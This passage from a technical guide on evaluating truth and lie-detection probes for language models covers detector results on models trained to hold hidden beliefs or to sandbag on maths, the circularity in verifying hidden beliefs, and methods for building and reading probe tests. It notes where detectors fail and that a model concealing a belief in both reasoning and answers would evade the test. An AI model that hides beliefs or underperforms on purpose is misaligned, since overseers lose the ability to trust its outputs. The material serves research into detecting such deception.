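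| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answer probabilities for 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first detector retained some information, with an AUROC of 0.75, even though its accuracy makes it look useless. Cooney and colleagues had set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, and that threshold no longer suited the trained models. Still, an AUROC of 0.75 is far too low to support a claim about what a particular model believes.

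The detectors seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers used a prompt instead of training to produce the same gender secret, the first and third detectors also did badly, so they had probably never detected this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 with the prompt, so the training is the more likely cause of its failure.

How much these failures count against the detectors depends on whether the models held the hidden beliefs. Cooney and colleagues discarded training examples whose reasoning didn't clearly show the belief. But they trained the models on the reasoning that remained, so the models may have learned to write "the user is female" without believing it. To check, they set new tasks that depend on the belief without asking about it, such as translating a user's sentence into French, where "I was pleased" has different masculine and feminine forms.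 The Qwen 3.5 gender models acted on the hidden belief in 60% of cases and the Qwen 3.6 gender models in 78%, while the maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. Cooney and colleagues call the verification "only probabilistic evidence" and warn that even a perfect detector might not score 100%.

The method of verification also favours some detectors. A separate model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected for beliefs that show up in the reasoning. They describe the problem as circular, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that someone can already detect in some setting, and it would exclude a model that concealed a belief in both its reasoning and its answers.

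## How should a set of stability tests be built and read?

A researcher can build a set of stability tests by collecting a few hundred facts that the model gets right, writing each one in every form to be tested, and choosing how to score the results before looking at them. Interpreting the results takes as much care, because the same probe readings can be perfect on one standard score and no better than guessing on another.

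### Choosing and writing the statements

To check that a model knows a fact, von Klinski and colleagues ask about it five times with ordinary random sampling and keep the fact only if the answers are correct. If all five answers must be right, a fact the model gets right four times in five still has a 33% chance of passing (0.8⁵). Varying the question makes the filter stricter. Asking both "Is Paris in France?" and "Is Paris outside France?" also catches a model that tends to say yes.

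The filter makes truth and belief agree on every item, so the researcher also needs a smaller set of claims that the model consistently gets wrong. A probe that reads belief should match the model's answers on these claims.

Each fact then becomes a block of sentences. For example, Paris can be paired with France or Germany, with or without "not", in two wordings and two languages, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sentences. Half the sentences in each form are true, so "not" by itself doesn't indicate whether a sentence is true. Taking the false country from another fact, as Marks and Tegmark did, keeps the sentences similar in length and prevents any country's name from revealing the answer. Every sentence should end with a full stop, because the probe reads the last token.

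Likelihood is harder to balance, because true affirmative sentences are more probable than false ones. The researcher can record the log probability the model gives each sentence and calculate the AUROC of that number alone for each sentence form. A form on which likelihood scores well can't by itself show that a probe tracks truth, so the set also needs forms, such as negation, on which likelihood scores badly.

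### Splitting the data and fixing the settings

If the researcher splits the sentences at random, "Paris is in France" may end up in the training data and "Paris is not in France" in the test data. It is better to hold out whole facts, forms and topics. With six topics and four forms, for example, the probe can train on five topics in three forms. The remaining sentences then provide separate tests:

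| | Forms used in training | Held-out form |
|---|---|---|
| New facts on the training topics | Baseline | Effect of the new form |
| Held-out topic | Effect of the new topic | Both changes at once |

The choice of layer should depend only on validation data, which are kept out of both training and testing. Von Klinski and colleagues take the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC. This rule is reasonable if the validation data are varied enough. If they contain only affirmative sentences, however, the rule could easily pick one of the early layers where Poulis and colleagues found inverted readings for negated sentences. For two older probes, the rule selected layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B, and von Klinski and colleagues overrode it using a separate role-play dataset.

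Picking the layer with the best test score inflates that score. Suppose a probe performs at chance, with its AUROC varying around 0.5 by about 0.03 at each of 32 layers. If the layers varied independently, the best one would average about 0.56. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but it is always upward. A plot of every layer's score is still useful alongside the result from a layer chosen in advance.

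The threshold should stay fixed too. If the probe subtracts an average activation, it should subtract the training average from every test sentence, whatever its form.

### Comparing with text alone and with random labels

A text-only classifier, trained and tested on the same split as the probe, shows how well the labels can be predicted from wording alone. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined six benchmarks for detecting false answers and found that four put the correct answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple measure of text similarity reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to a model. They therefore flag any detector that scores within 0.05 of the text measure. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a text-only classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the activation probe on Gemma.

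A close match leaves open whether the probe relies on wording, since the two could succeed for different reasons. To find out, the researcher needs sentences whose wording suggests the wrong answer.

Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real task is much weaker evidence that the activations encode part of speech.

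For truth probes, the researcher can give each fact one random label, keep it for every rewording and flip it for negations. If the same facts appear in training and testing, the amount by which the score exceeds 0.5 shows how well memorised facts carry over to new forms. If the test facts are new, the score should be about 0.5, and a clearly higher score suggests a leak between the training and test sets.

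When forms differ in their share of true sentences, the researcher should shuffle the real labels within each form. Otherwise a probe trained on the real labels could outperform the shuffled-label probes just by recognising the form and guessing its more common label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly shuffles labels within each position in a text. On Llama 3.1 8B, its probes trained on real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 AUROC.

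Random-label scores should be read with some caution. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that Hewitt and Liang's random-label task is unlike a natural language task because its best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that scores on the task dropped substantially when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one. The scores therefore depend on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

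### When the scores disagree

Suppose a probe gives these invented readings. The last column shows what happens if the researcher centres each form separately, by subtracting that form's own average activation.

| Sentence | True? | Reading | Reading after centring each form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | yes | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| The city of Paris is in Germany. | no | 0.6 | 0.29 |
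| The city of Paris is not in Germany. | yes | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | no | 0.1 | 0.29 |

Before centring, the true sentence scores higher within each form, so both AUROCs are 1.0. The scores for each statement and its negation also add up to exactly 1. But at a threshold of 0.5, the probe labels "Paris is in Germany" true and "Paris is not in Germany" false, so its accuracy is only 50%.

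Pooling all four sentences gives an AUROC of 0.75. When each form has equal numbers of true and false sentences, pooled AUROC is the average of four comparisons:

| True sentences | False sentences | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Affirmative | 1 |
| Negated | Negated | 1 |
| Affirmative | Negated | 1 |
| Negated | Affirmative | 0 |

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the general formula, which weights each comparison by its share of the pairs. The zero arises because "not" lowers readings so much that true negated sentences score below false affirmative ones. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) uses the same cross-group comparisons to find classifiers that score one group's texts too high or too low.

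Centring each form hides this fault. For a linear probe, it subtracts the form's average from w·h, the sum that goes into the sigmoid. The affirmative sums are 2.20 and 0.41, with an average of 1.30, so they become 0.90 and −0.90. The negated sums become the same two numbers. Accuracy and pooled AUROC both rise to their maximum, although the probe's direction hasn't changed. The correction works only because the researcher knows which sentences belong to each form and has made half of them true. Someone scoring a single new sentence can't do this. Centring is fine for testing whether two forms share a truth direction, but it can't show that their readings are comparable.

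Other faults produce different patterns. The readings below are in the same order as the sentences above, and the last column is the average distance between 1 and the sum of the readings for a statement and its negation.

| Probe | Readings | AUROC within each form | Pooled AUROC | Accuracy | Gap from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 0 |
| The example above | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 50% | 0 |
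| Negated truths too low | 0.9, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 75% | 0.2 |
| Detects only "not" | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |

AUROC within a form shows whether the probe can rank that form's sentences. A pooled AUROC of 1 means a single threshold would work for every form, and accuracy shows whether the chosen threshold does. The gap from 1 tests whether the readings could be degrees of belief, but three of the four faulty probes pass it. Another coherence check, which needs no labels, catches the fault in the worked example. Paris can't be in both France and Germany, so the readings for those two claims shouldn't add up to more than 1, but they add up to 1.5.

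Consistency errors also need to be scaled. An average shift of only 0.02 from rewording is half the gap between true and false statements if their readings average 0.52 and 0.48. Schouten and colleagues divide each error by the effect of a relevant premise. For paraphrases, the researcher can divide by the difference between the average true and false readings.

### Finding out why a probe failed

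A failure on a new form has at least five possible causes. The table shows the results that each would typically produce.

| Cause | Do the test items survive a check by hand? | Does the model answer correctly in this form? | Does a probe retrained on this form work at the same layer? | Does the original training work at another layer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | No | Varies | Varies | Varies |
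| The model lacks the fact | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wrong layer | Yes | Yes | Varies | Yes |
| The probe missed a direction that exists | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
| Information absent at the token probed | Yes | Possibly | No | No |

Checking the test items takes little work, so it should come first. Bhandari and colleagues found that their models often responded to questions about obscure people and things by asking for clarification, which the automatic scoring marked as wrong. A probe could lose points on such items even if its readings were correct.

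Retraining a probe on the form where it failed shows whether the information is missing or the original probe's direction missed it. In Poulis and colleagues' counting tasks, for example, a retrained probe did much better than a transferred one. Probing every layer then shows whether the problem was the direction or a poor choice of layer, such as an early layer that inverts negation. Haller and colleagues retrained a probe on misspelt text but did not probe every layer.

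If retrained probes fail at every layer, the model may lack the fact, or the information may be missing only at the probed token. The model's own answers can help to tell these apart. A correct answer suggests that the model works out the truth at a later token or stores it in a form these probes can't read. A wrong answer is less informative, because a model can answer badly despite having the information, as Llama 3.2 3B did in Arabic. A finding that the information is absent therefore applies only to the probes and tokens tried so far.

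When retraining works, the next step is to train one probe on the old and new forms together. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that a failed transfer may mean only that the first probe missed a general direction. If the joint probe succeeds on both forms, one direction can separate true from false statements in both, though it may be the sum of two directions that are each specific to one form.

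Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, add a small number of examples of the failed form and watch the old score as well as the new one. They tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another:

- On sentences with an irrelevant negation added, 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap for one model, and the old score held. The original training data had lacked variety.
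- On misspelt sentences, neither score changed much, which suggests a weakness in the model.
- On sentences about numbers, the gap closed but the old score fell. The new test set turned out to be so formulaic that three simple rules could get over 80% of it right.

A fall in a linear probe's old score could also mean that the two forms need different directions. These researchers retrained whole networks, which have much more capacity to fit both forms.

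Retraining a probe can also create differences that aren't in the model's representation of truth. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals and fitted a new probe on the ally conversations for each version. These probes' AUROCs on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted on another version and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same conversations. But frozen probes can do worse than retrained ones. When the model had to infer the secret bit instead of reading it, frozen probes fell as low as 0.282 in a version of Gemma-2-9B, while retrained ones reached 1.000. Both results are worth reporting, because a frozen probe tests whether a reading keeps its meaning, while a retrained one tests whether the information is available.

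### How many facts are enough?

Two hundred facts in 16 forms make 3,200 sentences, but these are much less informative than 3,200 unrelated ones. If the model is confused about Oranjestad, the probe may get many of its 16 sentences wrong. For m facts in k forms each, where results for the same fact have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of sentences is

n_eff = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

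With ρ = 0.5, the 3,200 sentences give about as much information as 376 independent ones. If accuracy is 80%, the standard error is then 2.1 percentage points instead of 0.7.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports results from a maths benchmark with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points. Allowing for the fact that many items were translations of the same question raised it to 1.62, so the 2,500 items gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

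The simplest remedy is to average each fact's results and treat the averages as the data. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of how language models respond to mental health disclosures, does this with 42 symptoms and five rewordings of each item. This method is cautious because it treats all results for the same symptom as perfectly correlated. A bootstrap suits AUROC better, since AUROC isn't an average over sentences. It repeatedly draws whole facts at random, with all their forms, and recalculates the score each time. The library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups like this. Permutation tests should also keep each fact's sentences together when shuffling labels.

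*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual standard-error formulas are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, and that the version for grouped questions also has problems. Adding more forms of the same 40 facts wouldn't solve this. For a claim about new topics, the relevant sample size is the number of topics.

Testing two forms on the same facts makes the comparison between them more precise. Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on 200 facts in both English and French. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of their difference is 4.0 points. If results for the same fact have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them fact by fact lowers the standard error to 2.8 points.

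Running more tests makes a probe more likely to pass at least one by luck. A probe that performs at chance has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests at the 5% level. The researcher should report all 20 results and correct for the number of tests.

### After a form has repaired a probe

Once a probe's training data includes negated sentences, doing well on other negated sentences shows that the repair worked, but no longer shows that the probe handles forms it wasn't built for. Von Klinski and colleagues accept this about their own probe. They built its training data to rule out rival explanations, and they write that its perfect scores against those explanations "should not come as a big surprise".

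A form can also stop being a fair test without entering the training data. If a researcher tries five probes on French sentences and publishes the best one, French is no longer a fair test of that probe, because the researcher used the French scores to choose it. The same applies to choosing a layer or threshold after seeing the results, and to retraining a probe to diagnose a failure.

It therefore helps to divide the forms into three groups at the start: one for training, one for choosing settings and diagnosing failures, and one that isn't used until the probe is final. If the probe fails on a form from the last group and the researcher repairs the probe, that form joins the training group and a new one has to replace it. The replacement should differ in whatever caused the failure. For example, if the repair used sentences with "not", "Paris isn't in Germany" would be too easy a test.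 "Paris lies outside Germany" would be better because it reverses the claim without a negation word that the probe could have learned to handle.
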